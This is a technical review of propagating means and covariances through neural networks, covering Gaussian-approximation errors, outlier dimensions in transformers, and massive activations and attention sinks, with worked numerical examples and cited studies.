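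Accurate covariances matter less when a network trains through the approximation. Wright and colleagues trained small Bayesian networks on nine regression datasets, once with their series and once with the older formulas. The series gave slightly better predictions on five datasets and slightly worse predictions on one, and all the differences were smaller than the variation between data splits. Kuang and Lin give an example in which Z is standard normal and a method wrongly computes the variance of aZ as 2a. Training can still make the computed variance match a target of σ² by setting a = σ²/2. Kuang and Lin therefore trained their Bayesian networks by sampling and checked the formulas afterwards. On the two datasets they highlight, each extra term of Wright and colleagues' series brought the estimate closer to the one from a million samples, and the exact formulas came closest.

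### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

These difficulties do not arise in a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian input. The pre-activations are Gaussian, so the exact formulas give the true mean and variance of the output for any weights, trained or not. Thompson and McCrory checked this on a trained network with 12 hidden neurons that predicts the health of lithium-ion batteries. The gap between their formula and Monte Carlo sampling shrank as one over the square root of the number of samples, up to a million samples, as expected if sampling is the only source of error.

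A second hidden layer receives sums of ReLU outputs, which are only approximately Gaussian, and treating them as Gaussian can produce large errors. Kuang and Lin give an example that uses step functions. The hidden value is 2 when a standard normal input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has mean 1 and variance 1. The output is α if the hidden value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%, so the estimated output has mean 0.023α and standard deviation 0.15α, both of which grow without limit as α increases.

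Features that share a direction cause the same problem in a less contrived setting. In the example with 1,000 neurons and a shared κ, covariance propagation gives the correct mean of 564 and standard deviation of 540 for the sum of the outputs. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts 2,008 from this sum and applies a ReLU. Its true average output is about 8.4, because large values of κ give the sum a long upper tail, but the Gaussian estimate is 0.6. An error in the shape of one layer's estimated distribution therefore becomes an error in the next layer's mean, and the estimates for all later layers inherit it.

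Kuang and Lin prove a bound on how such errors accumulate. They measure error as the largest difference between the true and approximate averages of any test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1. When the input noise is small, halving its standard deviation makes their method's error about 16 times smaller. The tangent line's error generally becomes only 4 times smaller, because the tangent line leaves out the shift in the mean that a curved function causes.

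Over several layers the bound has the form

Δₖ ≤ CₖΔₖ₋₁ + Eₖ,

where Δₖ is the error after layer k, Eₖ is the new error from treating that layer's output as Gaussian, and Cₖ depends on the layer's weights and nonlinearity. If every layer adds 0.01 and every C is 1.1, the bound after ten layers is 0.16. If every C is 2, it is 10. A small error in each layer therefore guarantees little about a deep network with large weights, though the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

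The theorem requires the nonlinearity to have four bounded derivatives, as GELU and sine do but ReLU does not. It also doesn't directly cover tail probabilities, because the probability of exceeding a threshold is the average of a step function, which has no bounded derivative at the threshold.

### When means and covariances are enough

The tests on trained networks all added Gaussian noise to a particular input. If the input is instead an image drawn at random from the dataset, its distribution is already non-Gaussian before the first layer, and the accuracy of covariance propagation depends on whether the network uses statistics of the images beyond their means and covariances.

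Means and covariances are sometimes enough for the whole task. In the XOR problem, one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate, but the covariance is +1 in one and −1 in the other. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) uses an adapted XOR problem to follow means and covariances through a network, then shows that classification performance on MNIST depends largely on how the layers transform them. This is encouraging, but MNIST is one of the easiest image datasets.

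Other tasks depend entirely on information that covariance propagation discards. Suppose each input has three coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the class is the sign of their product. Within each class, the means and covariances are all zero and the variances are all 1. A network can learn to separate the classes perfectly, but covariance propagation would estimate the same output for both.

Real image classifiers seem to move from the first kind of task towards the second as they train. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) reports that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 use the mean and covariance of their inputs first and higher-order statistics only later. The paper conjectures that this holds for any parametric model that learns a classification task by stochastic gradient descent. The title of *Neural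 Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) makes the same claim. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) finds the pattern in a calculation for a single artificial neuron, where the updates use means and variances first and non-Gaussian statistics begin to help at third order.

If the pattern holds generally, estimates based on covariances should get worse during training, at least for inputs drawn from the data. The experiments in these papers didn't measure that directly. They tested which statistics of the data a network uses to classify, so they don't show how large the error in an estimated mean or variance would be.

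### Attention

Covariance propagation has no exact formula yet for the attention layers of a transformer. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token visible to it, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the visible tokens' vectors. Wright and colleagues' series assumes that each output depends on one pre-activation, but every softmax weight depends on all the scores. Kuang and Lin say that their method does not apply to softmax either, and that the case "appears to remain an open problem". Solving softmax would still leave the product of the weights and the vectors, which are also random and may be correlated with the weights.

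The tangent-line method needs only derivatives, so it can be applied to attention without a new formula, but it is unreliable when the scores vary a lot. With two tokens, the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the difference between their scores. If D has mean 0 and standard deviation 4, the weight is close to 0 or 1 on most inputs. The slope at D = 0 is 1/4, so the tangent line gives the weight a variance of (1/4)² × 16 = 1, four times the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

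## Outlier dimensions in transformers, 2021 to 2026

In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream, called outlier dimensions, are far larger than the rest in most layers and for most tokens. Treating a pre-activation as Gaussian usually relies on it being a sum of many small terms. If a few terms are much larger than the others, a sum of thousands of terms can behave like a sum of three or four.

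### How researchers found them

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found outlier dimensions in BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in masked words, and in several similar models. Each layer of BERT ends with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales each token's vector to mean zero and standard deviation one, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues generally counted a coordinate as an outlier if its scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In the base version of BERT, 2 of the 768 coordinates met this test.

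Setting those two coordinates to zero in every layer raised the model's average loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing two other randomly chosen coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Two released copies of the same BERT configuration had outliers in different positions, so the positions are probably arbitrary.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found the same coordinates through cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both lengths. The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate's share of the similarity can be computed. In one layer of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

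A coordinate that always equalled 180 would affect only the means of pre-activations, so Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the outlier coordinates drive the differences between token pairs. When they removed the top coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the remaining 767 explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original similarities. In GPT-2's final layer, the remaining coordinates explained 82% after removing one and 23% after removing three. The outliers therefore vary a lot between tokens as well as having large averages.

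Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate similarity are not the ones that matter most to the model's predictions. The damage Kovaleva and colleagues saw does not necessarily contradict this, because they zeroed a coordinate in every layer, while Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed it in one late layer at a time.

### Growth with model size

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to store activations as 8-bit integers. Values that are quantized together share a scale, so one very large value makes the scale coarse and the small values round to zero. Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. The other coordinates usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5.

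| Model | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value of the commonest outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq, 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq, 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq, 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

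Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift in outliers between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. But the models at those two sizes come from different developers, and the change looks smooth when plotted against perplexity, a measure of prediction error, instead of size. Zeroing the outliers raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for zeroing the same number of random coordinates.

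The largest activation varies widely among newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, whereas it takes hundreds of directions to account for as much in other models. Some of the largest values may occur at only a few tokens, so a maximum of 8,000 does not by itself show that a coordinate is large throughout the text.

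*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) looks for outliers in the attention weights. One coordinate stands out in the output weights of all 32 layers of LLaMA-1-7B, and a different one does so in LLaMA-2-7B. LLaMA-1-7B has 52 coordinates that stand out in at least three layers, LLaMA-2-7B has 54, and LLaMA-3-8B has 164. These counts describe weights, so they don't measure the coordinates' share of the activations' variance.

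### The effective number of terms

Suppose a pre-activation is a sum of independent terms with variances σ², where each variance includes the effect of the weight. The effective number of terms is

(Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴.

The effective number of terms in a sum is (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, which equals n when n terms have equal variance. If the terms are independent and each has excess kurtosis k, each adds kσ⁴ to the sum's fourth moment beyond the Gaussian amount. Dividing the total excess by the square of the sum's variance gives an excess kurtosis of kΣσ⁴/(Σσ²)², which is k divided by the effective number of terms.

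For example, a layer might have 4,096 independent coordinates, three with variance 10,000 and the rest with variance 1. If all the weights are 1, the variances add up to 30,000 + 4,093 = 34,093, and their squares add up to 300,004,093. The effective number of terms is 34,093²/300,004,093, or about 3.9. If each term has a kurtosis of 9, the sum has a kurtosis of 4.5, compared with 3.001 if all the variances were equal.

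Variance propagation gives exactly the right variance here because the coordinates are independent, but the sum's distribution is not Gaussian. Suppose each of the three large coordinates is 995 on 1% of tokens and about −10 on the rest, which gives it mean 0 and variance 10,000. The sum has a standard deviation of 185, and a Gaussian would exceed four times that, or 739, with probability 0.00003. The actual sum exceeds 739 whenever at least one of the three coordinates is 995, which happens on about 3% of tokens, more than 900 times the Gaussian estimate.

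The next layer's weights can raise or lower the effective number of terms. If the weight on each large coordinate is 0.01 instead of 1, every term has variance 1 and the effective number is 4,096 again.

Figures from Dettmers and colleagues for a 6.7-billion-parameter model allow a rough estimate of the effective number. The most common outlier is large on about 75% of tokens, with a median value of −40 and quartiles of −44 and −35. If it is near zero on the other tokens, its variance is roughly 330, compared with about 1 for an ordinary coordinate. Six such coordinates among 4,096 would give an effective number between 50 and 60 if they were independent and all the weights were equal, which might be enough for a reasonable Gaussian approximation. But if all six rose and fell together, they would act like one term with a variance of about 36 × 330 ≈ 12,000, and the effective number would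 be 1.8.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related measure, which it calls kurtosis. It takes each coordinate's root-mean-square value across tokens, then divides the average fourth power of these values by the square of their average second power. The minimum is 1, when all coordinates have the same scale. The measure equals the number of coordinates divided by their effective number, if the effective number is computed from mean squares instead of variances. For the example with three large coordinates, it is 4,096/3.87, or about 1,060.

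Trained models reach similar scores. One layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model peaked above 1,000 during training, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged over 600 across its layers. A large but constant coordinate also raises this score, although it adds no variance. He et al. report that subtracting the means first makes no qualitative difference.

### Normalization makes coordinates dependent

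Most transformers normalize the residual stream before passing it to each layer. Many use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square value and omits LayerNorm's mean subtraction and bias. Both methods divide each coordinate by a number that depends on all the coordinates in the vector.

This hardly matters when the coordinates have similar scales, because normalization then divides every token by nearly the same number. For example, the mean square of 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates varies by only about 2% between tokens.

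An outlier can greatly change the root-mean-square value that RMSNorm divides by. Suppose one coordinate is 0 on half of the tokens and 300 on the other half, while the other 4,095 are independent standard normals. The root-mean-square value is about 1 on the first half and √((4,095 + 90,000)/4,096) = 4.8 on the second. After RMSNorm, the ordinary coordinates have variance 1 on the first half and 0.04 on the second.

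The ordinary coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because they all shrink on the same tokens. Any weighted sum of them has a kurtosis of 5.5, however many terms it has, and exceeds four standard deviations about 30 times as often as a Gaussian would. Covariance propagation would not capture this even if every covariance were correct. Coordinates with nonzero means also become correlated. For example, two with mean 1 and variance 1 have a correlation of about 0.23 after normalization.

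If the outlier were 300 on every token, normalization would simply divide everything by 4.8 and create almost no dependence.

### Testing the causes

Each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match therefore leaves the model's output unchanged, at least if normalization treats all directions alike. So there is no obvious reason for a large feature to line up with a single coordinate instead of spreading over all of them.

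Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outlier dimensions in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of 131,072 tokens. This criterion is much looser than that of Dettmers and colleagues. They also measured the kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token, which should be 3 if features point in random directions. It was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations.

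Elhage and colleagues first tested whether LayerNorm causes the outliers, since it has a separate learned scaling factor for each coordinate. A model with a single shared factor and no mean subtraction had activations with tails at least as heavy. Later work by He and colleagues removed the learned factors, and outliers still appeared. Elhage and colleagues also tested whether limited numerical precision favours single coordinates. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream learned just as well.

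In one of those models, every layer used the same rotation. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates where the layers did their computation. When every layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer caused the tails, because it stores and adjusts the weights in those coordinates, but said they had not proved it.

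Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.01), plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by η. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.714, 0.700), and Adam again moves by η along each axis. In the original coordinates, that step moves the first weight by 1.41η and the second not at all. Rotating the coordinates therefore changes Adam's path but not gradient descent's.

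A post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter model developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. This direct test is good evidence that Adam contributes to outlier coordinates, though the model was very small.

He and colleagues found that architecture matters too. Their Outlier Protected block removes the usual normalization layers, scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream, and limits the attention scores separately to keep training stable. They also tried SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates computed from the gradients. The models in the table have 125 million parameters and 768 coordinates, and were all trained without dropout at the same high learning rate. The effective number of coordinates is 768 divided by the average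 kurtosis.

| Architecture and optimizer | Kurtosis | Effective number of coordinates | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 61.4 | 13 | 15.40 |
| Standard, SOAP | 5.1 | 151 | 14.80 |
| Outlier Protected, Adam | 12.0 | 64 | 14.96 |
| Outlier Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 640 | 14.71 |

Either change greatly reduces the outliers and slightly improves predictions. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight's update separately. Lower learning rates also reduced the outliers, as did a larger ε, the constant that limits Adam's scaling. At 7 billion parameters, however, the larger ε slowed learning considerably.

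Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested this kind of prevention at a larger scale. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They also used a normalization layer with one shared scale and added a learned projection after the token embeddings. Excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models, and training took 2% longer. This is strong evidence that a capable model doesn't need outlier coordinates, but the result doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

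Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning seems to affect outliers much less. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight tasks, and the differences were small. One likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a model that already has outliers.

### Fewer outliers can mean more correlation

He and colleagues derive an identity that links outliers to correlations. The squared dot products of every pair of coordinates across tokens, including each coordinate with itself, have the same sum as the squared dot products of every pair of tokens. When a layer maps all tokens to similar vectors, this sum is large, so either some coordinates are much larger than others or different coordinates are strongly correlated. In their 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average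 similarity above 0.8.

They acknowledge that the identity doesn't determine how the total divides between the two. A model without outlier coordinates can therefore still have strongly correlated coordinates. For example, the residual stream of the model that Elhage and colleagues trained with one shared rotation looked free of outliers only because the rotation had spread them out.

### Which repairs help an estimate

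Most of the available repairs come from research on similarity measures or on storing activations with fewer bits. They must serve a different purpose in an estimator, which has to approximate the distribution of each pre-activation accurately.

| Repair | Unequal scales | Correlations | Dependence without correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardizing each coordinate | Fixed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
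| Rotation | Mostly fixed | Can get worse | Not fixed |
| Whitening | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |
| Treating the outliers separately | Fixed for the rest | Fixed where the outliers cause them | Fixed where the outliers cause it |
| Heavier-tailed fit | Unchanged | Only if the fit includes them | Only if the fit includes it |

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Standardization makes cosine similarity agree better with human judgments of word similarity. It changes nothing for an estimator, because the weights have to grow by the same factor that the coordinates shrink. In the example with three large coordinates, their variances fall from 10,000 to 1, but their weights rise from 1 to 100, so the effective number of terms is still 3.9.

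Rotation is popular for storing models in 4 bits. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses it to remove outliers from the residual stream without changing the model's output. *OffQ* (2026) reports that even after the best rotations, activations still have a variance large enough to make 4-bit storage unreliable.

Rotation can make variance propagation much less accurate. Suppose a rotation spreads the three large coordinates evenly over all 4,096, giving each new coordinate a variance of 34,093/4,096 = 8.3. The sum of all squared variances and covariances stays at about 300 million, but the squares of the new variances contribute only about 284,000. Covariances make up the rest, so the coordinates, which were independent before, now have a typical correlation of 0.51. If a neuron's only input before the rotation was one of the large coordinates, its variance is still 10,000,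 but variance propagation in the rotated coordinates gives 8.3 because it ignores the covariances.

Rotation also doesn't make each coordinate Gaussian across tokens, which is the sense that matters for an estimator. Elhage and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 3 after rotation, but they measured it over the coordinates of a single token. In this example, each rotated coordinate is still a sum of about 3.9 effective terms when the token varies.

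Whitening also removes the correlations, so the variance of any pre-activation is exactly the sum of its squared weights in the whitened coordinates. Whitening provides the same information as a full covariance matrix and has the same limits. The coordinates that shrink together after RMSNorm are already uncorrelated, so whitening only rescales them, and their sum keeps its kurtosis of 5.5. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* raises this objection to an estimator that recombines whitened activations as if they were independent, and fits a heavier-tailed distribution instead. Giving each coordinate heavier tails separately would correct the shape of each term but not the dependence between terms. A distribution with a random scale shared across coordinates could also capture the way they shrink together.

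Treating the outliers separately is the most promising of these repairs. Dettmers and colleagues already do this for arithmetic by multiplying at most seven coordinates in 16-bit precision and the rest in 8-bit. *QUIK* (2023) reports that each layer's outlier positions are the same across datasets, so a small sample is enough to find them. An estimator could fix the values of the outlier coordinates, treat the rest as Gaussian, and then average over the outliers' joint distribution. This is similar to conditioning on the shared direction after a single training step. In the example with three large coordinates, it gives the correct 3% chance of exceeding 739. It also removes most of the dependence that normalization introduces, because the divisor is nearly constant once the outliers are known.

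A grid over seven coordinates would be too large to evaluate, so in practice the outliers' joint values would have to come from sampled tokens. The method would still miss any event that requires an outlier value too rare to appear in the sample. It also depends on the dominant directions lining up with coordinates. In a model trained to avoid outlier coordinates, one would first have to check for dominant directions that don't line up with coordinates, for example by computing the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

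## Massive activations and attention sinks, 2023 to 2026

Outlier dimensions are large at many tokens. Massive activations are usually much larger, but they appear in only a few coordinates at a few tokens, most often the first in the text. The same tokens tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention weights although they carry little information. The papers on these effects measure activations and attention weights but don't test methods that propagate means or variances, so any implications for such methods are inferences.

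### The two discoveries

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found attention sinks while trying to save memory in long conversations. A language model stores two vectors for every earlier token, a key that determines the token's attention score and a value that enters the weighted average. Storing these vectors for only the most recent tokens saves memory, but it gave Llama-2-13B a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when the model kept the last 1,024 tokens. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

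The content of those first tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. In Llama-2-7B, attention concentrated on the first token in every layer after the first two. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to softmax, whose weights must add up to 1 and so must go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first token, so it is always available to receive that weight.

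*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports extreme activation values. It counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | First token, and first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | First token |
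| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | First token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

In each of these models, the massive activations occur in just two coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. No coordinate in the two LLaMA2 models meets Dettmers and colleagues' criterion for an outlier dimension.

Massive activations also vary little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's perplexity at 5.47, while setting them to zero made it infinite. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases that the model adds regardless of the input.

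### How a token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the process through Llama and Qwen models. It starts in an early feed-forward network, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. This network computes two sets of weighted sums from the normalized input h. It passes one set through SiLU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. It then multiplies each result by the corresponding sum in the other set and takes weighted sums of the products.

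If SiLU changes little, each output is a quadratic function of h. In Llama 2 7B, a single direction s dominates this function for the coordinates with massive activations, so their outputs are approximately

λ(s·h)² = λd cos²θ,

where λ is a constant for each coordinate, d is the number of coordinates and θ is the angle between h and s. With d = 4,096, a token pointing in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, which gives an output of about λ. If the cosine is 0.5, the output is 1,024λ. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

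The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect. Later layers add comparatively little to these coordinates, so the extreme values persist in the residual stream until one or more blocks near the end of the network cancel them.

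Normalization then makes the affected tokens nearly identical. Suppose the first token in LLaMA2-7B has coordinates of 2,557 and −1,507, the averages that Sun, Chen and colleagues report, and its other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5. Its root-mean-square value is 46.4, so RMSNorm turns the two large coordinates into 55.1 and −32.5 and shrinks the others to about 0.01, leaving almost none of the token's own content.

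Assuming independence can also cause a large error in this step. The two large coordinates have standard deviations of 141 and 83, each 5.5% of the coordinate's average. If they rise and fall in proportion, RMSNorm cancels the variation and the first coordinate stays at 55.1. A linear approximation that treats them as independent instead gives the first coordinate a standard deviation of 1.1 after normalization, about as large as an ordinary token's coordinates.

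The next attention layer computes keys from these nearly constant vectors, so their keys are nearly constant too. In some attention heads, the current token's query usually matches this nearly constant key better than the other keys, so the affected token gets a high score in almost every text.

### Where the explanations differ

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes massive activations to one layer, using Qwen3-4B as the main example. Shi, Wang and colleagues find that both the feed-forward network's weights and the learned scaling factors in the normalization before it matter. At layer 7, normalization amplifies the first token much more than the others, and the feed-forward network then amplifies it further. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5 7B, so the single-layer description doesn't seem to hold for every model.

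Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They tested whether SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged at the first token in six models, and judged that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately meets this condition. The cosine similarity between SiLU's inputs and outputs was 0.97 in that model, 0.92 in a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

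Mao and colleagues instead trace massive activations to a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one random sequence, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four tokens. They then replaced the whole input with random heavy-tailed numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into either of two other coordinates.

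The two explanations disagree less than they seem to, and both predict a quadratic response to a narrow trigger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out their detailed derivation for Llama 2 7B, the model where the condition holds best, and said that the details differ in other models. Mao and colleagues also prove that the output grows with the square of the triggering coordinate x once x is large, because SiLU then keeps some of the products and removes the rest. The newer explanation covers more models, but Mao and colleagues say that some models may need several coordinates, and they don't explain how training selects the coordinates.

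They also forced coordinate 894 to other values at the first token and measured that token's average share of attention in the next layer. The share was 0.89 without intervention and fell to about 0.46 when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower. This is good causal evidence that the trigger strengthens the sink. Part of the remaining 0.46 is unavoidable because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. In a text of ten tokens with equal attention weights, the first token would receive an average share of 0.29.

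### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model to test whether sinks and massive activations depend on each other. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

| Variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
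| Tanh-like function instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The third variant has more sinks than the standard model, although its largest activation is 25 times smaller. The last variant has far fewer sinks, but its largest activation is ten times as large. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports a strong sink at the first token without large outliers, in a model trained with a modified attention mask. Searching the residual stream for extreme values therefore does not reliably find sinks, and an estimator would have to check the attention weights directly.

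### Pooled over tokens, the distribution is a mixture

Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate, and that coordinate is standard normal at all other tokens. The mean is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The mean square is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,001, so the variance is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 31.6.

Only 0.1% of tokens exceed 10, but a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation would exceed 10 with probability 39%, because 10 is 9/31.6 = 0.28 standard deviations above the mean.

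| Quantity | Fitted Gaussian | True mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens above 10 | 39% | 0.1% |
| Share of tokens above 500 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.1% |
| Mean after a ReLU | 13.1 | 1.4 |

The Gaussian makes moderately large values far too common and extreme values far too rare. It also gives the next layer a mean that is nine times too high. These errors come from the assumed shape, since the Gaussian's own mean and variance are exactly right.

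In LLaMA2-7B, a single activation of 2,557 in a text of 4,096 tokens would give its coordinate a standard deviation of 40 across the text, while most coordinates have standard deviations below 1.

A Gaussian approximation can fail before any activation is massive. Suppose the triggering coordinate of LLaMA-3.2-1B is 8.8 at one token in 1,000 and standard normal at the rest. Its variance is 1.08, so a check of means and variances at the layer's input would miss the problem. But the feed-forward network responds to roughly the square of this coordinate, and the variance of the square is 7.8, compared with 2.3 for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The Gaussian gives a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ that the square exceeds 50, while the true probability is 0.1%.

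All of this applies only when we pool tokens from different positions. If we follow the first position separately, its coordinate is large and varies little relative to its size.

### Variance when attention averages over tokens

If an attention head's weights wⱼ are fixed and the values it averages are independent with variance σ², the variance of one output coordinate is

σ² Σⱼ wⱼ².

With equal weights on m tokens, this variance is σ²/m, the usual reduction from averaging. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) gives the matrix version, σ²AAᵀ, where each row of A holds the weights for one position. The diagonal entries of σ²AAᵀ are the variances above, and the off-diagonal entries are covariances between the outputs at different positions.

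With a sink, the result depends on whether the sink's value varies. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a layer where the first token received 83% of the attention on average. Suppose a head gives the first token this weight and spreads the other 17% evenly over 999 tokens, with σ² = 1.

| Attention weights | Variance of the output |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on 1,000 tokens | 0.001 |
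| 83% on a sink whose value varies like the others | 0.69 |
| 83% on a sink whose value is constant | 0.00003 |

In the second row, the first token contributes 0.83² = 0.69 and the others contribute 0.17²/999 = 0.00003. The head behaves as if it averaged 1/0.69 ≈ 1.5 tokens instead of 1,000. The outputs at different positions are also almost perfectly correlated, because they share the sink's value.

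The third row is closer to what the measurements suggest. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the contribution from tokens with massive activations was nearly identical at every position and similar across inputs. A constant contributes no variance, so the variance estimate is about 35 times too high if it assumes equal weights, and about 24,000 times too high if it uses the right weights but treats the sink as an ordinary random token.

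Real attention weights vary with the input, though, and this can matter more than either formula. Suppose the sink's weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its constant value differs by 1 from the average of the other values. The variation in weight then adds 0.1² × 1² = 0.01 to the variance, about 350 times the figure in the third row. An estimator that treats the weights as fixed would leave out almost all the variance.

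The weight also changes with the length of the text. If a sink's score is 8.5 higher than all the others, softmax gives it 98% of the weight among 100 tokens, 83% among 1,000 and 33% among 10,000. A single average weight for the head would therefore be wrong at most positions.

Some heads may behave more like a switch than an average. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks are an implicit gate that lets the model reduce a head's effect when the context has nothing useful for it. Suppose a head attends only to a sink with value 0 on 90% of inputs, and only to one informative token with a standard normal value on the other 10%. Its output has variance 0.1 and kurtosis 30. The output is more than four standard deviations above its mean on about 1% of inputs, over 300 times as often as a Gaussian would be.

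### Conditioning on the token, or using a constant

The simplest fix is to keep separate statistics for each type of token. In the example with one massive value in 1,000, 99.9% of the variance comes from the difference between the two types. Treating them separately leaves a standard normal and a constant, both easy to propagate.

The first token's activations can be computed exactly. The token attends only to itself, so its activations in every layer don't depend on the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same special token, running the model once on that token gives all of its activations. If the first token is random, there is one case for each vocabulary item, or 128,256 cases for Llama 3 8B.

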